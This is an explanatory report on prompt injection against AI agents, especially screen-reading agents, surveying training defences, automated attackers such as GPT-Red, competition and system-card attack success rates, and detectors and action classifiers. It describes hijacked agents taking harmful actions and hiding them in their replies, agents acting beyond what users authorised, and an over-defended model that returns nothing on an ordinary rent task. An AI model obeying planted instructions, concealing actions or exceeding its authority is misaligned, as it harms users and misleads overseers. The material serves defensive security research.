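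*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate inputs but changes the training. It pairs each input that contains a planted instruction with two answers, one to the real instruction and one to the planted one, and trains the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

*SecAlign* always put the planted instruction at the end of the data in its training examples. When *Meta-SecAlign* applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, whatever its label. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. The model's success rate on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and banking, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one example, when asked to adjust a rent payment, it returned nothing.

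*Meta-SecAlign* puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and uses the original model's answers as training targets. With these changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks and turned to the attacker's task in 1.2% of WASP scenarios, down from 20.2%.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the same training on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.2% of the time. When the attacker could make up to 800 attempts per task and learn from the results, the rate was 78.8%, close to the 81.3% for a model with no defence. They reduced this to 8.8% by also training on much stronger attacks. Both defended models had the same label, so the improvement came from how they had learned to use it.

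### A different vector for data

A language model normally gives a word the same initial vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, so the model has to infer the word's role from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the initial vectors so that they also encode the role.

The method rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in the vector two at a time and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The rotation preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them, so the model can reuse much of what it has learned about how words relate. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate, and text on a web page cannot undo the rotation.

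Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues made this change to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for versions that used delimiters and a written explanation, with little change in usefulness for most models. The average success rate of attacks hidden in documents fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set.

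The researchers also checked whether the models' internal activations showed which tokens were data. A simple classifier could identify them from the first layer onward, with 100% accuracy at that layer. When the researchers gave planted instructions ordinary vectors instead of rotated ones, the model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation was helping. But the model still followed some instructions that it had represented as data, so labeling data clearly isn't enough unless the model also uses the label every time it matters.

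Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside an ordinary model can guarantee this. They begin with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

*P = ½(1 − TV)*

*TV* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The second step is that a model's attention mechanism mixes information from untrusted text into the calculation that selects the next action. The third is that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in endless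 ways.

The first step does not seem to apply to ASIDE's input, where rotation keeps the two kinds of vector apart. For a model's deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap but do not prove it. The second and third steps are more persuasive and fit ASIDE's results. A proof that perfection cannot be guaranteed doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. The paper also excludes designs that enforce the separation, such as a model whose attention cannot carry untrusted text into control decisions, or a separate program that authorises each action.

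### Evidence from images

The experiments described so far, on StruQ, SecAlign, ASIDE and the separation score, all used text. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) notes that researchers have done comparatively little work on defences for image input. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) relies on StruQ and related methods when it discusses separating instructions from data in systems that take images.

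*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) presents an attack on vision-language models and tests it against several defences, including a system prompt with the instruction to treat text inside images as data and never as a command. With this prompt, the three reported success rates fell from 47% to 36%, from 47% to 11%, and from 85% to 14%. The instruction clearly had an effect, unlike the warning in VPI-Bench, but an attacker still had a good chance of success.

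Training on text can also help a model resist attacks in images, though not reliably. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that an adaptive attack in images succeeded against its version of Qwen3.6-27B. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained their version of the same model more heavily, using only text, and found that it resisted such attacks.

The most informative experiment is in *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models obey text in images less readily than ordinary text. It gave six models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, one as text and the other as a picture of text. For example, one instruction was to answer in French and the other was to answer in German. The models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the picture. They could read the pictures, since they nearly always followed the instruction in an image when it was the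 only one.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues turned this preference into a defence by converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They tested it on banking tasks in AgentDojo, using all the attacks that automated methods and human experts had found. The gap between text and images depends heavily on the model. With the defence, the share of cases in which at least one attack worked fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

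It also depends on training. Developers mostly use text to teach models to follow instructions, and use images mainly as things to describe. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions written in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The training data contained no attacks, but the models had learned from it that an image could contain instructions to follow.

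This is a problem for screen-reading agents, which need to act on what an image shows. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues expect that training a model to operate graphical interfaces would shrink the gap in the same way, but they did not test such an agent. They also say their defence offers no protection for screenshots, because text in a screenshot is already in the form the defence would give it.

### Labelling the whole screenshot

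Screenshots are in one respect easier to label than other data, because the agent's program takes every screenshot itself. It can label the whole image untrusted, and nothing in the image can change that label. An email assistant, by contrast, may have trouble deciding whether a forwarded paragraph is the user's request or somebody else's text. A vision-language model also converts image patches to vectors with a different matrix from the one it uses for words, so it already has a distinction, somewhat like ASIDE's, between a typed request and a picture of one.

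But the agent can't follow such a label strictly. The definition of prompt injection used by Chen, Peng and colleagues excludes cases where an agent should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's request. Those cases are routine on a screen, as with the hotel's booking form. The agent has to judge which requests on the screen serve the user, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement.

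Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences against requests that look routine. They built 360 pages from imitations of ten websites, each with a pop-up that resembled an ordinary notice and did not reveal the attacker's goal. They gave an automated attacker information about how each defence worked and let it revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's final action, such as downloading a file, before any defence raised an alarm.

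The attacks succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time against agents that used only screenshots, across ten defences, and 91.99% of the time against agents that also used the page's code, across eleven. The defences included detectors and checks on actions as well as instructions in the prompt, so the averages don't isolate the value of a label. They do show that a rule against obeying suspicious commands may not help much when the command looks like part of the website.

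A separate channel for commands would not help a screen-reading agent much, although it worked for telephone networks. After the change to common-channel signalling, an exchange carried conversations without interpreting them, so nothing callers said or whistled could control it. Callers could still ask for a connection by dialling a number, but the exchange handled that request separately and could bill for it. A screen-reading agent is more like an exchange that must listen to the conversation and connect the callers to any number they agree on, because what the agent reads is supposed to influence what it does.

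*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on a model. The results for text are consistent with that but don't prove it. The fall from 78.8% to 8.8% on AgentDojo shows that training can make attacks much harder. A component that chooses the agent's actions without receiving the screenshot would be closer to the telephone network's solution, but it would have to decide how to handle the booking form before learning what the form asked for.

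## Training models to ignore instructions on the screen

A label on a message protects an agent only if the model has learned to act on it. StruQ and SecAlign taught this to open models that read text. OpenAI and Anthropic now train their commercial models to do the same, and OpenAI uses a second model to write the attacks used in training. Both companies also put detectors and other safeguards around their models, so only tests with those safeguards switched off show what training achieves alone. In such tests, attacks on Anthropic's screen-reading agents succeed far less often than they did in early 2026, although the improvement has been uneven.

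### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by their source. The system prompt, which the operator writes, ranks highest. The user's messages come next, and tool results come last. Screenshots usually reach the model as tool results, so text on a screen has the lowest rank. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher rank.

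Suppose the hotel agent's operator forbids bookings above €500 a night, the user sets a limit of €150, and a banner on the page contains an instruction to book a room at €240. The agent should keep to €150, because the user's instructions take priority over text on the page. If the user asked for a room at €600, the agent should refuse, because users can't override the operator's limit.

Developers teach the ranking with examples of correct answers. The correct answer follows both instructions if they are compatible, but if they conflict, it is the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. As with StruQ and SecAlign, training makes the correct answers more likely but does not guarantee them.

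Like the tool-result label, the ranking applies to a whole screenshot, so it can't separate the booking form from a hostile review. Text can also get a higher rank by accident. If a user copies a paragraph from a website into a message to the agent, the paragraph gets the user's rank.

### A model that writes the attacks

A model needs many examples of attacks to learn to resist them, and people write attacks slowly. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI built to write them automatically. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models at the same time by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, an email or a web page, and what counted as a successful attack.

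GPT-Red scored when it made a defender fail, and a defender scored when it resisted the attack and still completed its original task. If resisting the attack had been enough, a defender could have scored well by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep scoring.

OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model after it has learned from general data. By the end, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for each release since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described an automated attacker for the company's browser agent. OpenAI does not release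 GPT-Red because real attackers could use it.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios copied from a public competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so the gap may partly be due to GPT-Red making more attempts. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

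The training seems to have worked well against the attacks it covered. One type of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections. That term usually refers to attacks in the message a model receives, not in a page it reads, so the figure may be a poor guide to how Sol handles hostile websites. For indirect attacks through browsing and developer tools, OpenAI reports only that the model scored above 97% on several of its benchmarks, so the failure rate on those could be almost 3%.

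OpenAI also checked whether the model had become safer by becoming less useful, and found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

It is less clear how much this training helps with screenshots. GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted summary, reports that OpenAI still needs people to test attacks in images and attacks over several turns. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this gap. If the summary is right, the automated training is weakest on images, which screen-reading agents depend on most.

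### A public competition

Attacks by people provide a check on this kind of result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

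The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface through screenshots. In each, the participant wrote content that an outsider could plausibly control, and the agent read it partway through a task. The harmful action was always close to the agent's legitimate work, so the agent couldn't reject it as irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent sorting a user's inbox might mark an email about an important contract deadline as read.

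An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program usually checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. The attack success rate, the share of all attempts that passed every check, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These headline rates exclude hijackings that the agent revealed in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. If a user lets an agent work unattended, learning of the action after the money has gone is of limited use.

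Attacks through graphical interfaces (computer use) succeeded 3.13% of the time on average, compared with 2.51% for coding and 4.82% for tool use. But for some models, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in computer use as in tool use. The rates were 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus 4.5.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between attack success rates and scores on a set of hard science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more, which is plausible, though they could not vary the training themselves. Training for resistance did not guarantee a good result either. The 70-billion-parameter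 SecAlign model, which had such training, belonged to a group of open-weight models that were generally less resistant than Claude and GPT.

The rates do not estimate what happens to ordinary users, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. An attacker who posts a hotel review for unknown users to find would have neither advantage. But the agent also had only one turn in which to fail, and participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

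### Fifteen attempts at one model

Gray Swan, the two government institutes and several developers built a benchmark on the competition, with 28 new scenarios. Participants again searched for attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked across many models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and the attacker tries to cause harm that the user cannot undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

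Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. The last column of this table shows what that probability would be if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt, measured | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
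| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have safeguards. Any such safeguards would make the other models look more resistant, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

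The last column uses the same calculation that gave 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. For *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

For Opus 5, *p* is 0.2% and *k* is 15, so *P* is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. The measured value is lower, at 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a true *p* of 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

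A better explanation is that *p* varies from one scenario to another. Suppose attacks succeeded 20% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%, as it is for Opus 5, but even with unlimited attempts, the attacker could break only 1% of the scenarios. Such variation always makes the success rate over several attempts lower than the formula's prediction.

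The gap between the formula's results and the measured rates grows with more attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Persistence helps attackers less than the formula predicts, which is good, but the gap also means that there are weak spots the average doesn't show. An attacker who happens to find one may need only a few attempts. The benchmark also takes its attempts from a fixed list, so a failure doesn't help the attacker choose the next attack, as it could in a real campaign. In the competition, successes against each model built up at a roughly steady rate, and people who kept trying continued to succeed.

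### A million page visits

Even a small success probability *p* matters when agents read a very large number of pages. If agents met one attack on each of a million page visits, and each attack had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes would be 1,000,000 × 0.002, or 2,000, whether or not the attempts were independent.

Most pages contain no attack. If one page in 10,000 did, a million visits would include 100 attacks. At a success rate of 0.2% per attack, the expected number of successes would be 0.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 18% if the attacks were independent. The risk depends on both the model and how common hostile pages are, and the developer controls only the model.

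Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Anthropic points out that one hostile text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a victim. Many of those agents run the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Failures are therefore likely to come in clusters, with none for months and then many users affected by one page.

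### Computer use since early 2026

Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for agents that operate a graphical interface, and in February 2026 those rates were high. According to the news site VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, an attack on the model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, with safeguards off and extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts) on. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. Training the model to resist instructions in code and command output evidently did not make it resist them as reliably on a screen.

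With a *p* of 17.8%, the formula predicts that an attacker will almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The measured success rate was 78.6%, which matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three.

Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43%, down from 17.8%. It also reports that attacks in a browser test succeeded in one of 148 environments, compared with 80% of environments against Opus 4.6.

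The card for Opus 5, from July 2026, has the most useful comparison, because Anthropic ran four models through the same tests. For computer use, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks against the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. For browser use, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 environments that Anthropic keeps out of training, with ten attempts at each. The browser attacks could appear in a screenshot or in the page's text, so only the computer-use results are purely about reading a screen. All figures below are for extended thinking without safeguards.

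| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Computer use, attempts that succeeded | Computer use, scenarios broken | Browser use, attempts that succeeded | Browser use, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
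| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every column. Its remaining failures fit the explanation that *p* varies. The computer-use rate of 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded. In the browser test, all of the roughly 48 successes came from 11 of the 129 environments, where nearly half the attacks succeeded.

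The models rank differently from test to test, so a good score on one test is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks elsewhere. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use, but attacks in the browser succeeded against it eight times as often as against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had the worst result on the benchmark and the best in the browser. Extended thinking has no consistent effect either. It made Sonnet 5 more resistant in computer use, where the attack success rate without it was 6.04%, but made Opus 4.8 less resistant in the browser, where the rate without it was 17.8%.

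Newer models do not always resist attacks better. VentureBeat gives the success rates of browser attacks from the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, which also used 129 environments: 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. In July, the rate for Mythos 5, a later model, was 29.7%. Tests can also change a lot. Attacks on Mythos Preview broke less than 1% of the environments in April but succeeded in 5.9% of attempts in May, so the newer attacks must have been much stronger. In 2025, Anthropic reported a browser rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 by itself, but this does not mean that it was more resistant than Opus 4.8, because it faced a different attacker.

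### The newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

According to the card's summary, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. This could be consistent with the good test results if those instructions arrive by some route other than a tool result. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from Opus 5, and pasting is one way a stranger's words can be given the user's authority. But the guide covers behaviour in general, and the connection is only a guess.

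Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that followed in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. The screen had also been the weak point for Opus 4.6 in February.

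Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. Better vision should help an agent find the right button, but it could just as easily help it read a hostile message. Given the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, it would be unwise to assume that either new model has Opus 5's low rates.

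### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Some observers think prompt injection is close to being solved, at least in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases this view mainly on the browser test, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards on. The results without safeguards also give some support, as the success rate of computer-use attacks on Anthropic's Opus models fell from 17.8% to 0.54% in less than six months. The tests also favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase their chance of detection.

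A fixed set of attacks overstates the robustness of a model that came later. People found the attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark in early 2026 on the models of that time. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A list of attacks on weaker models can therefore make a stronger one look almost invulnerable. The organisers reduced this problem by choosing attacks that worked on many models, but they could not include attacks that people would have found by concentrating on Opus 5.

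After the competition, each participating company received the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. This is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but a later model may have trained on attacks similar to those in the next test. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It retired an older benchmark from Gray Swan because Anthropic's models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

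Much of this criticism does not apply to the computer-use test, since Shade adapts to the scenarios. However, its fourteen scenarios are too few to represent everything an agent might see on a screen, and one more vulnerable scenario would have doubled the number that Opus 5 failed. Anthropic normally also pays outsiders to attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

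Another objection is that developers mostly test their own products. Anthropic chose the browser environments and ran the models. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% comes from attacks by GPT-Red, the same attacker used to train the model. The test used new scenarios, but the model had trained far more against GPT-Red than against any other attacker. Outside involvement helps, and the competition paper has authors from the British and American institutes as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

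Developers also choose what to publish. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks through connectors to other services. Anthropic, by contrast, has published unfavorable results for its own models, including the 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

Even independent tests can be hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from another developer, reports results from Gray Swan's Shade attacker and warns that Shade was trained against Claude models. Shade may therefore be better at exploiting Claude's weaknesses than Beam's, which would make Beam look stronger than it is. For the same reason, an equally low attack success rate against Shade is more impressive for Claude than for a model Shade wasn't trained against.

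Even if the tests were perfect, a low failure rate would not guarantee safety, and an attack that gets through may work widely. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that beat the most resistant model usually beat many others. Training can reduce a known weakness, as it did for the OpenAI attack whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 10%, but it can't show that no similar weakness remains. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

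Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injected instructions is not enough alone. They recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted content out of its control flow.

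## Filtering out hostile content

Some attacks still work on a trained model, so developers also put filters around it. Some filters look for hostile content before the agent acts on it, and others look for harmful actions before the computer carries them out. Web browsers once had built-in filters against hostile text, but their makers withdrew them after years of bypasses. Websites got stronger protection from rules that treat all text the same way, hostile or not, but no such rule exists for the meaning of a picture.

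### Text that the browser runs as code

The web's version of the problem is cross-site scripting, or XSS. A web page is a text file that mixes content with instructions to the browser. In HTML, the language of web pages, a less-than sign starts a tag, and some tags contain scripts, which are programs the browser runs. Suppose a guest types a script into the hotel site's review box, and the site copies the review into its page unchanged. When people open the page, their browsers run the script as if the hotel had written it, so it can read what they see there or make bookings in their names.

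This is stored XSS, because the site stores the script. In reflected XSS, the script is in a link. For example, if a search page repeats the visitor's search term, an attacker can send someone a link whose search term is a script.

Many developers first tried blocklists, which remove or reject strings known to be dangerous. But browsers accept scripts in many parts of a page and in several character encodings, and they repair badly written HTML instead of rejecting it. A blocklist has to cover every variation that any browser will run, and a new browser feature can add more. Blocklists can also damage harmless text, such as a code example on a programming forum.

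### The rise and fall of the XSS Auditor

Browser makers tried to catch these attacks in the browser. Google added a filter called the XSS Auditor to Chrome in 2010, according to Acunetix's *XSS Auditor*. As Chrome processed a page, the filter checked for script text that had also appeared in the browser's request for that page, which suggested a reflected attack. It was not designed to stop stored XSS, such as a script in a hotel review, according to the Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*.

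Chrome's XSS Auditor looked for scripts in a page that also appeared in the request, but a match did not prove an attack, because a harmless page can contain the same script. Chrome also had no safe way to respond to a match. An attacker could trick it into removing one of the site's own security scripts or, if it blocked the whole page instead, use the block to find out whether the page contained a particular piece of text. Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019) recounts that Chrome began by removing scripts, switched to blocking pages in 2016, and later switched back because information leaks seemed the worse problem. Microsoft's Edge had a similar filter, and text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018) describes how attackers used such filters to create XSS flaws on sites that had none.

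In 2018 the Google security engineer Eduardo Vela Nava said his team had found no evidence that XSS Auditor stopped any XSS. Over three months, the team had examined every internal XSS bug that triggered the Auditor and bypassed it each time. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) also quotes his complaint that developers saw little reason to fix a bug when the browser reported blocking the attack.

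Google announced the Auditor's removal on 15 July 2019. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) gave five reasons: the filter had many bypasses, it broke some legitimate sites, there was no good response to a detection, it leaked information between sites, and the leaks were hard to fix. Google disabled it on 5 August and removed it for Chrome 78. Microsoft had dropped Edge's filter the year before. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, had its own filter until 2021, when *Intent to Remove* (Fulgham, 2021) called the filter's benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

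### Encoding everything by rule

Templates, which are pages with gaps for values such as a guest's name or review, worked better. Before the software fills a gap, it encodes the characters that could start an instruction. For example, it replaces each less-than sign with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a less-than sign but never treats as the start of a tag. The rules depend on where the gap is. Inside a quoted setting, the software also has to encode quotation marks, because one of them could end the setting early. Modern template systems detect where each gap is and apply the right rule automatically.

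Content Security Policy (CSP) adds a second protection by letting the site tell the browser which scripts may run. The site can, for instance, allow only scripts labelled with a new random number that it generates for each page. A script in a guest review would lack the number, so the browser would refuse to run it even if the site had forgotten to encode the review. CSP protects only sites that use it, but Security Boulevard considers it more effective than the Auditor and harder to bypass when sites implement it correctly.

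The Auditor's test for hostile scripts was imperfect, so an attacker could look for a script that it would misclassify. A template applies the same rule to a complaint about street noise and to a malicious script, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. It also raises no false alarms, since visitors see every review exactly as its author typed it. As long as the software encodes every value correctly for its place on the page, the browser cannot run a review as code.

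### Detectors that read the screenshot first

Detectors for screen-reading agents are more like the Auditor than like templates. SnapGuard (Du et al., April 2026) checks each screenshot before the agent receives it, without needing the page's code or the user's request.

SnapGuard first measures how much the strength of edges varies across the image. For each pixel it calculates the gradient *∇x*, which is large where brightness changes sharply, and then takes the variance of the gradient's size:

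*φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²*

*E* is the average over all pixels. Ordinary pages mix text, photographs and empty space, so they tend to have a high variance. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two hostile ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard also extracts the text from the screenshot and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint writing. It then searches for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for credentials and invitations to follow a link.

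Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 948 harmless images and 2,185 hostile ones from eight sets of published attacks. It detected 66% of attacks on average, ranging from 13% for one set of altered product images to 82% for one set from VPI-Bench. It raised false alarms on 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of other harmless images. It took 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent extracting text. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, raised no false alarms, but it detected only 55% of attacks and took 14.5 seconds per image. GPT-4o detected more than 90% of the attacks from WASP and almost none of those that altered an image's pixels.

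A false alarm rate of 14% is too high for everyday use. An agent that took 20 screenshots to book a hotel room would trigger almost three false alarms on average, and the checks would add 36 seconds. If one screenshot in 10,000 were hostile, SnapGuard would raise about 1,400 false alarms for each hostile screenshot and miss a third of the hostile ones. Even a better detector would have difficulty because ordinary websites also contain constant prompts to enter passwords and click on links.

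The results may also overstate SnapGuard's accuracy. All eight sets of attacks are older than the detector, so nobody designed them to evade it. Du and colleagues found that random visual noise did not reduce its accuracy, but random noise, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to the detector.

### Probes and action classifiers

In AI research, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The ASIDE experiments used one to recognise data tokens. Running such a probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic also uses the word "probe" for software that inspects tool results before Claude acts on them, but it doesn't say whether this software reads internal activations. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers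 that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

When a probe flags content in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it adds a warning to the model's input, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. False alarms are fairly harmless because the agent can keep working. But the model still receives the hostile text, and the warning helps only if the model acts on it.

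Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026, adds a classifier, a separate model that checks the agent's requested actions against the user's messages and can block them. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, which could contain instructions from a hostile page, or the agent's explanations, which a hijacked agent could use to justify a bad action. If a page tricks the agent into trying to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the transfer because the user never asked for it.

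The classifier has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking. A slower stage, which reasons before it decides, reviews only what the first stage flags. Anthropic measured the effect of adding the second stage:

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an overeager action (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
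| Allowed a data leak (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the system usable by removing most false alarms, but it let through about three times as many dangerous actions. "Overeager" actions are those where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, with no attacker involved. In most misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

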